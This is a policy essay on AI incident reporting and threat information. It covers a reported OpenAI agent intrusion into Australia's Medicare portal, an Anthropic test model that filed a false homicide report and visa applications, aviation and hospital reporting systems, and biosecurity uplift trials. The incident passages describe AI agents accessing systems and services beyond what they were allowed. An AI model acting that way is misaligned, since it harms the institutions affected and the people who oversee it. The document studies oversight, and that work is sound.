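OpenAI took 44 to 74 of the 84 days to detect the intrusion, depending on when in August it found it, and the remaining 10 to 40 days to give notice. Reporting deadlines in California and New York run from when a company discovers or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so a similar Australian deadline could have shortened only the notification stage. To shorten detection, a rule would have to make developers monitor their agents closely. OpenAI found this intrusion because an attack on somebody else led it to look back through its records.

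Notification also went badly. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reported that Marles met Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. The notification email went to an inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare payments, took four more days to investigate and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. Those four days mattered little because the intrusion was harmless and had ended in June, but they would matter a great deal if an agent were still inside a hospital network.

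The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* quotes Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, as saying that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed to meet these requirements. OpenAI is responsible for the timing and content of its reports, but getting them to the right place is partly the government's responsibility, because it has to publish an address and have people monitor it.

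OpenAI had no legal duty to report the breach. It and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify and would welcome a law requiring notification, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because they had "not received a formal report of crime", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

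### What Australia has decided about reporting

Press accounts disagree about whether Australia has adopted mandatory reporting or is only considering it. The Standard wrote that Australia "will require" companies to report, whereas UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* described a proposal to consider it. They differ because the government released two texts on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, compares the two texts.

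Officials from several agencies carried out the rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. It asks the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of incidents, including cyber incidents caused by AI agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions. In a joint statement, ministers also commit to legislation. Their protections, which include rapid notification of incidents to the government, "will be legislated through the AI Standards", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

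The reporting duty is not yet law, but ministers plan to introduce the bill in 2027. They have not defined "incident" or "rapidly", or decided which companies the duty will cover. They have also not published the full review, a decision Albanese attributed to national security, so outsiders cannot see what evidence led officials to recommend a time limit.

Protection for companies that report is less settled. Under Recommendation 4, the government would explore protections for those who disclose incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules for cyberattacks. These rules let officials use a company's voluntary account of an attack to contain the damage and warn others, but a regulator generally may not use it against the company. The regulator can still open a case if it gets the facts elsewhere. In a letter of 12 October, a parliamentary committee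 on AI had proposed extending the rules to frontier companies. The ministers accepted Recommendation 4 along with the rest but left limited use out of their statement, as Piper Alderman pointed out. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* nevertheless predicted that companies that report in time would receive some protection from penalties.

A law can require incident reports and also protect them. Since May 2025, Australian law has required certain businesses to report any ransom they pay to hackers. It also limits how officials may use the report and when a court may admit it as evidence against the business.

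The protection will be harder to design for AI because the government is also considering new crimes. One would apply when a company's model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A company that discovered such harm would want to know, before reporting it to the government, whether the report could lead to prosecution. If the statute is unclear, the company's lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as the law allows.

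### What each route misses

Mandatory reporting misses events that fall outside the legal definition of an incident and events that nobody in the company has noticed. Even when an event is reported, the report often comes late, and a deadline has little effect if nobody enforces it. Services Australia has had to report serious breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator since 2018. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that 117 of the 165 notices the agency sent between 2018–19 and 2024–25, or 71%, reached the regulator at least 50 days after the agency had learned of the breach. An internal audit in 2023 had already found that the agency was missing a 30-day statutory limit for assessing suspected breaches.

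The duty to report also has to fall on someone who can see the incident. The British government is examining how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the duty might apply only to "victims", the operators of essential services, and leave out AI companies. In the Medicare case, a duty on the victim would have produced no report, because the victim did not know about the incident. A duty on developers alone would miss incidents where a user downloads a model and runs it on private equipment, because the developer cannot see what the model does there. A government that wants reports of both kinds of incident needs to place the duty on both victims and developers. If both report the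 same incident, officials can compare their accounts.

Companies decide whether to send voluntary reports to the body and which details to include. Anthropic published an account of several incidents in 2026 without naming the systems involved. Public accounts like this can warn other developers, but to find out whether a rule failed, the body would also need to know which system was involved and which safeguards were in place.

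Whistleblowers can fill some of that gap by reporting what the company left out, but they rarely come forward, and the law protects them unevenly. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and the Medicare intrusion apparently broke no law. Contracts can also discourage disclosure. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements deterred staff from taking concerns to regulators. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool that lets insiders write anonymously to the AI Office, which helps those who are afraid to report but still depends on an insider noticing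 a problem.

Press stories and public databases depend heavily on the other routes. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page dates the Medicare intrusion to 18 June, but the database works from published reports, and the story broke only when Albanese announced it more than three months later. Public databases also hold only a small sample of incidents. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, whereas OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The counts are not directly comparable, since a database might treat all 53 cases as one incident, but the gap suggests that much stays inside companies. An opinion piece in Independent Australia proposes a public register of near misses, where organisations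 would report cases in which a person or safeguard stopped the harm. The register would at least collect cases that journalists have no reason to notice.

Government monitoring can detect incidents that nobody reports, but the monitors have to know what to look for. The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings of possibly malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. It still missed the agent in the Medicare portal. One likely reason is that an agent looking for health statistics behaves like an ordinary visitor most of the time. The Indian Express editorial *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* called the failure of governments to detect such intrusions "a terrifying asymmetry", noting that OpenAI's agents had also sought information from dozens of other institutions,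 including the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Officials with investigative powers can subpoena records that no voluntary report would include. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has subpoenaed OpenAI about incidents involving its models, but he needed the companies' disclosures to know there was something to investigate.

### The American demand for immediate disclosure

The United States had a similar incident a few weeks after Australia. In late September 2026 Anthropic detected that a model it was testing had misused several outside services, including the Philadelphia police tip line, where it had filed a false homicide report. The model had also submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website in August, and another in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them, and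 the model did not compromise the department's systems. The May application went unnoticed for about four months.

In October the Super Intelligence Force, the president's task force on AI, responded with a public statement in which its chair, Jay Clayton, demanded "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic towards everyone affected and the public. According to the statement, reporting breaches and repairing the damage was a mandatory national security duty for all AI companies. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reported that the administration would "not tolerate" late notice or inadequate repairs, and expected companies to cooperate with federal and state police.

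The statement named no penalty, did not explain how compliance would be checked, and has no statute behind it. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill still have reason to comply, so the demand may work for a company that has already decided to report and is wondering when. It gives much less incentive to a company that hopes nobody will find out. It is also unclear when the period for "immediate" reporting begins.

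The ten practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency give more detailed instructions, but they are voluntary. They treat detection as a separate phase, well before reporting. That suits the Medicare and visa cases, because both companies were slow to detect what had happened.

Emil Michael of the Pentagon is also to build an early-warning channel for the force, through which companies would report incidents. If the reports go no further than the Pentagon, companies will be disclosing their failures to one of their largest potential customers. Some may decide that candour helps the relationship, and others that it puts a contract at risk. The channel's designers will have to decide what the government may do with a report, a question American aviation settled half a century ago.

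### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines flight struck a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

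The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in much the same way ever since:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of cabin crew sends NASA an account of an unsafe situation.
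2. Analysts read it, look for urgent hazards and sometimes call the reporter for more detail.
3. NASA sends back a dated strip that carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
4. The analysts remove details that could identify the people involved and add the report to a public database.
5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

People who file reports are protected in two ways. First, the FAA may not use a report to the system in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime, in which case NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached. Second, when the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from radar records, it can record the violation but waives the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, acted inadvertently, was not involved in an accident or crime, did not show a lack of competence,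 and has had no finding of a violation in the previous five years.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports in a typical year and has received more than two million since 1976. The volume shows that people in aviation trust the system, but NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often errors occur, because people choose which events to report. A rise in reports about a particular runway might mean that the runway has become more dangerous, or that a newsletter reminded pilots to report.

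### The case for separating reports from punishment

Supporters of a similar system for AI can put the case as follows.

1. Companies and their staff know of failures that outsiders cannot discover.
2. They will keep some of these to themselves if a report could lead to punishment.
3. A promise of protection therefore brings in reports that the body would otherwise never see.
4. They will believe the promise only if the people who receive reports are separate from the people who punish.
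5. The lessons from the extra reports prevent more harm than the lost punishments would have prevented.

In both the Medicare and visa cases, the affected institution learned of the event from the developer. This is about as much support as two cases can give the claim about hidden knowledge.

It is harder to show that fear of punishment is the reason for silence. OpenAI faced no legal penalty for the Medicare intrusion, yet it took between 10 and 40 days to report it by email. It may have been checking its facts, or it may have worried about publicity. Legal protection would not help with publicity, because Albanese publicly disclosed the intrusion within about two weeks of receiving the report. The aviation system addresses both fears by removing names as well as penalties.

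Removing names is much less practical in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people work in American aviation, and a report about a missed altitude could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a body published an account of an unnamed developer whose agent had broken into a health portal while researching medicine spending, competitors and journalists could probably guess the company. Individual employees are easier to keep anonymous, so a channel modelled on NASA's might work better for engineers than for their employers. An engineer could describe a weakness in testing practice without revealing which laboratory has it, and analysts could combine accounts from several laboratories before publishing.

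The argument for sending reports to a body other than the regulator rests mainly on the FAA's experience. In AI, safety institutes are plausible recipients because they test models but usually cannot punish anyone. In Australia, the planned regulator would enforce the rules while the AI Safety Institute supplied expertise, so the institute could receive near-miss reports in confidence. It would have to be legally barred from passing names to the regulator, however, because informal promises may not outlast the staff who made them.

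*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead send reports to a government agency, copying American arrangements for civil aviation, nuclear power and dangerous research in the life sciences. Developers would define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify the agency when one occurs. The agency would then help change the company's safety and security procedures. It would need to know whose procedures failed, so reports could not be anonymous. The proposal focuses on national security threats, where an official may have to telephone the developer within the hour. Similarly, airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately and by name, while the confidential system handles the much larger number of lesser events.

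Whether the lessons outweigh the lost punishments depends on how the body uses the reports. If staff file them unread, the public gives up enforcement and gets nothing in return. If analysts find a fault that several companies share, one report could prevent several incidents, while a fine would mostly affect the company that paid it.

### Whether protection shelters negligence

Critics object that immunity lets a careless company escape the consequences of an incident by reporting it. Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution, and a reader of the government's plan could reasonably ask why a company whose agent breaks into a public system should benefit from reporting it three months later. Deterrence also prevents harm, because companies that expect forgiveness may spend less on supervision.

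The exclusions in the aviation rules meet part of this objection. The rules do not protect deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence or people with a recent violation on record, and a ten-day limit would have excluded OpenAI's report under most readings of "August". These conditions would need adapting for companies. A pilot's slip is inadvertent if the pilot did not mean to do it, but a company deploys thousands of agents and knows that some will misbehave. For a company, "inadvertent" would have to mean something like having taken reasonable precautions, which would exclude a company that released an agent after its own staff had warned of the danger. A company with so many agents is also likely to have a second violation within five years, and the five-year condition would then exclude it.

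Limited use, the Australian model, protects a company less than immunity does, because the company remains liable if the regulator can prove the case from evidence other than its report. For AI, most of that evidence is in the company's own logs, so limited use amounts to immunity in practice unless the regulator can compel the company to hand them over. A regulator with that power can open an investigation because of the report and prove its case from the logs, so the company may see little value in the protection. A legislature has to choose between these outcomes, and it could reasonably choose differently for near misses and injuries. It can also leave victims free to sue, since a promise by the regulator need not bind them.

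Protection may also be too weak to change a company's decision. Suppose that publicity about an incident would cost a company $10 million, the penalty would be another $10 million, and outsiders have a one in ten chance of discovering the incident. With full protection from the penalty, reporting still costs the company $10 million in publicity. Staying silent costs an average of $2 million, a tenth of the combined $20 million. A company that considers only money would not report. To change that, the government would have to add a fine of more than $80 million for concealment, raise the chance of discovery above one half, or keep the report confidential to prevent the publicity.

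These invented figures illustrate why forgiveness works best alongside penalties for hiding an incident and monitoring that makes hiding difficult. Pilots report under similar conditions. Radar and controllers may well have recorded the mistake already, filing takes a few minutes, and the pilots' names are kept out of it.

### What hospitals leave out

Hospitals provide evidence of how much reporting systems miss, because researchers can compare the reports with patients' medical records. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of older patients discharged from American hospitals in October 2008. Doctors reviewed the patients' records for cases in which care had caused harm, and investigators asked the hospitals which of these cases their staff had reported. The incident systems had captured about 14% of them.

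Administrators mainly attributed the missing reports to staff not recognising events as reportable, rather than to fear. This explained about 62% of the unreported events, and another 25% were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not reported in that case. Some harms looked like ordinary complications of treatment. Federal law had protected reports sent to certified patient safety organisations since 2005, but legal protection does not lead staff to report events they do not recognise as reportable. The hospitals also made few changes to their policies or practices in response to the events that staff did report.

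A team led by the physician David Classen obtained a more extreme result in 2011, when it reviewed 795 patient records at three American hospitals. The team used the Global Trigger Tool, a method in which nurses look for clues, such as an antidote to an overdose, then investigate whether something went wrong. The team found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had found 4.

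These studies cover harm to patients, much of it temporary, and a mild drug reaction is easier to miss than a break-in. But OpenAI and Anthropic both missed break-ins or false submissions for weeks or months, even though their agents had left records throughout. Developers could copy the trigger method by automatically searching agents' logs for warning signs, such as a refusal followed by access to the same material, and sending a sample to human reviewers. A rule-making body could require this search and ask what share of the incidents found had gone unreported by staff. This would give the body an estimate of what its reporting system misses, which it cannot get from the number of reports alone.

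### India's database without penalties

Ravindran and colleagues, whose guidelines set out India's present AI policy, proposed a national database where public bodies, companies and individuals could report AI incidents without facing penalties. The aim is to learn what goes wrong in India, where AI systems work in many languages and at a scale that foreign archives hardly cover. Building it is a medium-term task in their plan.

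Since 2022, India has required organisations to report listed cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, to CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, within six hours of noticing them. Failure to comply can bring imprisonment. The rule would cover a criminal attack on a bank's AI model, but probably not a model that wrongly refused thousands of loans, which is the kind of case the database is meant to collect.

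| System | Duty to report | Protection for those who report | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | None | Names removed; most fines and suspensions waived | No waiver if the FAA learns of the violation |
| Australia's planned law | Yes, with a deadline still to be set | Under consideration | "Significant penalties" |
| US demand to AI companies | Asserted, without a statute | None announced | Unspecified |
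| India's proposed database | None | No penalties for reporting | None |

Like the aviation system, India's proposal does not require reporting, but it lacks the incentive that leads pilots to report. American pilots report partly to earn a waiver of the penalty the FAA might otherwise impose. Where no AI law penalises the failure behind an incident, a company gains nothing from a promise not to penalise it, and publicity could still hurt the company. In that case, most companies will probably send few reports and favour incidents that reflect badly on a supplier.

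The database could still collect useful reports from users and government. Without waiting for an AI law, a government can order its departments to report failures and promise officials that a prompt report will not count against them. A welfare office that found its system had wrongly cut off a few hundred families would then have to report the error, and its officials would have some assurance about the consequences. The families could also file reports, if the form is in a language they read and does not ask them to prove that AI was responsible.

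## Threat information that arrives before any harm

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses*. Because no harm has occurred yet, a body that revises safety rules cannot handle a warning like this as it would the Medicare intrusion.

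Threat information is evidence of a danger that has not yet caused harm, such as a test result, a newly found weakness or intelligence about somebody's plans. Investigators can check an incident report against logs and victims' accounts, but they can't check a warning this way because the event hasn't happened. If no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, the precautions may have worked, or nobody may have tried, and outsiders can't tell which. Mistakes can therefore last for years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the error became clear only after an invasion, when inspectors could search the country. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

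Much threat information is also secret. The details that would convince a sceptic may be the ones an attacker needs, and publishing them can expose whoever obtained them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Reporting follows a defined event and goes one way, from a company to an authority, while sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust.

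### Tests before release

Safety institutes get much of their threat information by testing models before public release. Developers often give the American centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, and specialists from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

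Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sends its findings on chemical and biological risks directly to AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to its post *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Some developers of specialised biology tools withhold part of a tool's method or data to limit misuse. The post describes a test in which AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited public information. If agents can rebuild them, a rule that relies on withholding protects less than its drafters assumed.

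A test is more reliable the more closely it resembles what an attacker would have to do. Written questions are quick to run, but they reveal little about laboratory work. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes reported that the British institute had seen models improve at answering biology questions but still struggle to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

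*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

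Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Forecasters had expected a much larger effect, with median predictions of 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. Too few people finished for the comparison to detect a moderate difference, so the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may instead have made success less likely. The AI group also got further through the work and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

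Results from computer-based tests were more alarming. Zhang (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, on eight sets of biosecurity problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the two ratios are not directly comparable, but a body that saw only the computer results would probably overestimate what novices could do in a laboratory.

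The laboratory result was dated by November 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Some of the novices' failures therefore came from model errors that developers have since reduced, not only from a lack of the hands-on skill that text can't teach. The trial's results were published in February 2026, six months after it ended, so a body that relaxed a rule because of them would have relied on evidence about models that were already going out of date.

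### What companies and intelligence agencies know

Developers hold the most threat information, because they test models throughout training and can see what users ask for. They publish some of it in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts the outcome of biology experiments. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorised them. The test was careful, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided what to publish. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also by Turner, reviews how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

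Companies also learn from the misuse they stop. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Such a report is good evidence of what the company saw, but not of how many attempts it missed.

Vulnerability reports are the easiest threat information to check, since another engineer can try the same attack. Anthropic's Mythos preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Whoever finds a flaw usually keeps it secret until the software's owner has a repair ready. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced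 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury and two security agencies to form a clearinghouse to confirm flaws and coordinate repairs. A long run of vulnerability reports may also mean a release rule is out of date, but the order does not direct the clearinghouse to consider that.

Intelligence on hostile actors is the hardest to check. Security services hold it and usually share their judgement without the sources. A rule-making body may receive a briefing, or only a public speech like McCallum's. Outside researchers can sometimes provide evidence that anyone can examine. In July 2026, research by the University of Cambridge found that militants of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for combat operations and for designing explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The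 finding shows that a violent group wants this help, but not how much its weapons improved.

### Three channels

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, capabilities that could do large-scale harm, and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving evaluations or safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures and used them to improve their systems. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvement was.

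Governments are not part of the arrangement, although the Frontier Model Forum says it is exploring ways to include them. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the forum said it has no role in mandatory incident reporting. If one jailbreak worked on all six companies' models, each company could fix its own model without the institute that wrote the official safeguard test learning of the problem. The permitted uses of shared information include revising a company's internal policies, so the arrangement can lead to updated protocols, but only those that companies write for themselves.

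The June executive order instructed the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the US government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

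The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part, although OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model. In September the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents about the framework. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

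The published order has two weaknesses. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology might never be covered. Thirty days is also much shorter than the eight weeks Hong and colleagues needed, so reviewers have to rely on the quick tests that least resemble real laboratory work.

India would use its planned incident database as a third channel. *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommends extending the database to include "classified threat intelligence" on AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and hybrid threats (hostile campaigns that mix several methods), if officials can send and store it securely. Police and security agencies could then work with the AI Safety Institute and the expert committee to use this intelligence to develop risk frameworks for telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

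The wording ties this intelligence to "incidents", so evidence of a capability that nobody has used might not belong in the database. The design also puts secrets into a system meant to attract reports from companies and citizens and draw on regulators' smaller databases. Separate databases linked by a few shared reference numbers would be safer. India may have little to put in the secret part for now. The Strategic Foresight Group argues in a paper covered by StratNews Global that the country has no dedicated institution to assess extreme AI risks from a national security perspective.

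### Who sees the evidence

Most members of an expert committee have no security clearance, and some work for industry associations or companies. Showing all of them a secret test result is unwise, while showing none of them leaves the decision to the agency that supplied it. Tiered handling is a compromise:

1. A cleared subgroup of perhaps three to five members reads the full evidence, questions the people who produced it and can ask for the work to be repeated.
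2. The full body receives a summary with the main finding, the subgroup's confidence in it, any dissent and the proposed change of rule.
3. The public sees the changed rule, the reason for it and the date when the body will review it.

The subgroup needs at least one member who has never worked for the agency or company that supplied the evidence, because nobody else in the body can catch a mistake. It also needs a vetting system that academics can get through in a reasonable time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends vetting of this kind for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, and recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories. It draws on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities. The paper discloses that some of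 the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing.

Aviation security has used something close to the third tier. On 10 August 2006, British police announced that they had foiled a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. The authorities barred passengers from carrying liquids on board that day and gave a general reason without the evidence, much of which became public later in criminal trials. By the end of that year, officials had replaced the ban with a limit of 100 millilitres per container.

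### A dangerous result and no incident

Suppose the British institute repeats the laboratory trial with a model that is about to be released. Of 100 novices who use the model, 20 complete the core tasks, compared with 5 of 100 who don't. Nobody has been hurt, and California's and the EU's incident definitions do not cover a test result. The institute can't publish the evidence, because the transcripts show which advice helped the novices succeed.

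The institute should tell the developer at once, since only the developer can quickly delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. Meanwhile, the cleared subgroup checks whether both groups had the same laboratory and internet access, and whether the filters were off. If the filters were off, the result measures what the model can do once somebody defeats its safeguards, and the body still needs to know how hard that is. The subgroup also checks whether models that anyone can already download give the same help. If they do, delaying one release would achieve little.

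If the result survives these checks, the subgroup might report to the full body that novices with the model succeeded about four times as often at work relevant to biological weapons, and that it is more confident of the direction of the effect than of its size. How strong such evidence must be before a rule changes is a separate question. The institute could start with its own test method and require outside testers to try to get this kind of help from a model before any release. The public explanation could be that government tests found some models substantially increase novices' success at dangerous laboratory work.

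The wording of a safety rule can itself reveal dangerous information. If a rule requires blocking advice on one particular laboratory step, an attacker who reads it would learn which step matters. The published text should therefore name only the broad danger, and the specifics should go in a confidential annex for approved testers.

The main reason to act before an incident is that the first incident could be an epidemic. People who work on biological risk often point to Aum Shinrikyo, The Irish Times reported. The Japanese cult released sarin, a nerve gas, on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had earlier tried biological weapons and failed, partly through technical mistakes. The authorities learned of those attempts only after the sarin attack, so a body that relied on incident reports would not have known about them before then. The cult had money and intent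 but lacked skill, which is what a trial with novices measures.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a trial found a fivefold uplift. If, to use invented figures, the yearly chance were 1% before doubling and an outbreak killed a million people, the increase would add an expected 10,000 deaths a year, which would justify weeks or months of delay. But the doubling is a judgement, and the median forecast for the 2025 trial was too high. The case for reversible steps, such as additional tests, is therefore much stronger than the case for a lasting ban.

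### Secrecy, inflated threats and selective sharing

When the evidence for a rule is secret, people have to trust officials who may not have earned that trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" in place of verifiable evidence, and the same objection applies to rules based on secret evidence. Officials who control secret reviews could also abuse that power. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the June order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company is suing to overturn the designation.

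Tiered handling answers part of this objection because it keeps very little secret. A body has good reason to hide transcripts, laboratory details, test questions and the identity of sources. Publishing the procedure, the number of reviews and the list of participating companies would not help anyone build a weapon, yet the US government has kept the framework itself confidential. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation sees classified material and publishes reports on how the laws work, and an AI body could have a similar outsider. A company that wants to contest a finding could be given a special advocate, as in British courts, where these cleared lawyers examine secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it. This protection is imperfect because the advocate generally can't discuss that evidence with the client.

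People can also exaggerate threats without being dishonest. An agency that misses an attack suffers more than one that raises a false alarm. A company may gain from seeming to have built something formidable, or from rules that burden its competitors more than itself. Good trial design removes some of this bias. Hong and colleagues registered their main measures beforehand and used assessors who did not know the groups, so their result was clear even though it contradicted the forecasts. A body could require the same of tests it relies on, and could record warnings and check them later. For example, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that people were anticipating a serious AI-related biological scare or incident within a year, a forecast that can be checked by September 2027.

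A rule based on threat information should also have a date for retesting. The aviation limit on liquids was still in force at many airports nearly twenty years after the plot that prompted it. AI rules need retesting much sooner, perhaps every six months, because reassuring test results go out of date as quickly as alarming ones.

Selective sharing is harder to prevent. Under the forum's agreement and the June order, a company decides what to reveal, and it has the least reason to reveal a finding that would delay its product. Legislators have begun to reduce that discretion. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Signatories of the EU code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a risk report on each covered model.

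The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The concern is reasonable for jailbreaks and early suspicions, which companies exchange in large numbers. It is weaker for confirmed results that cross a danger level in a company's own safety framework. A legislature could require companies to report those results and leave the rest voluntary. Companies could respond by setting the levels higher or describing them more vaguely, so an institute would still need to test the models itself.

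## When evidence justifies changing a rule

An update trigger is a condition, such as a date, an event or a measured threshold, that obliges a body to review or change a protocol. Without one, a body can hold good evidence for years and not act on it, because nothing requires it to decide at a particular time. The decision should then depend on how likely the harm is, how much of it a stricter rule would prevent, and what burdens the rule would impose.

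### A date: choosing influenza vaccines

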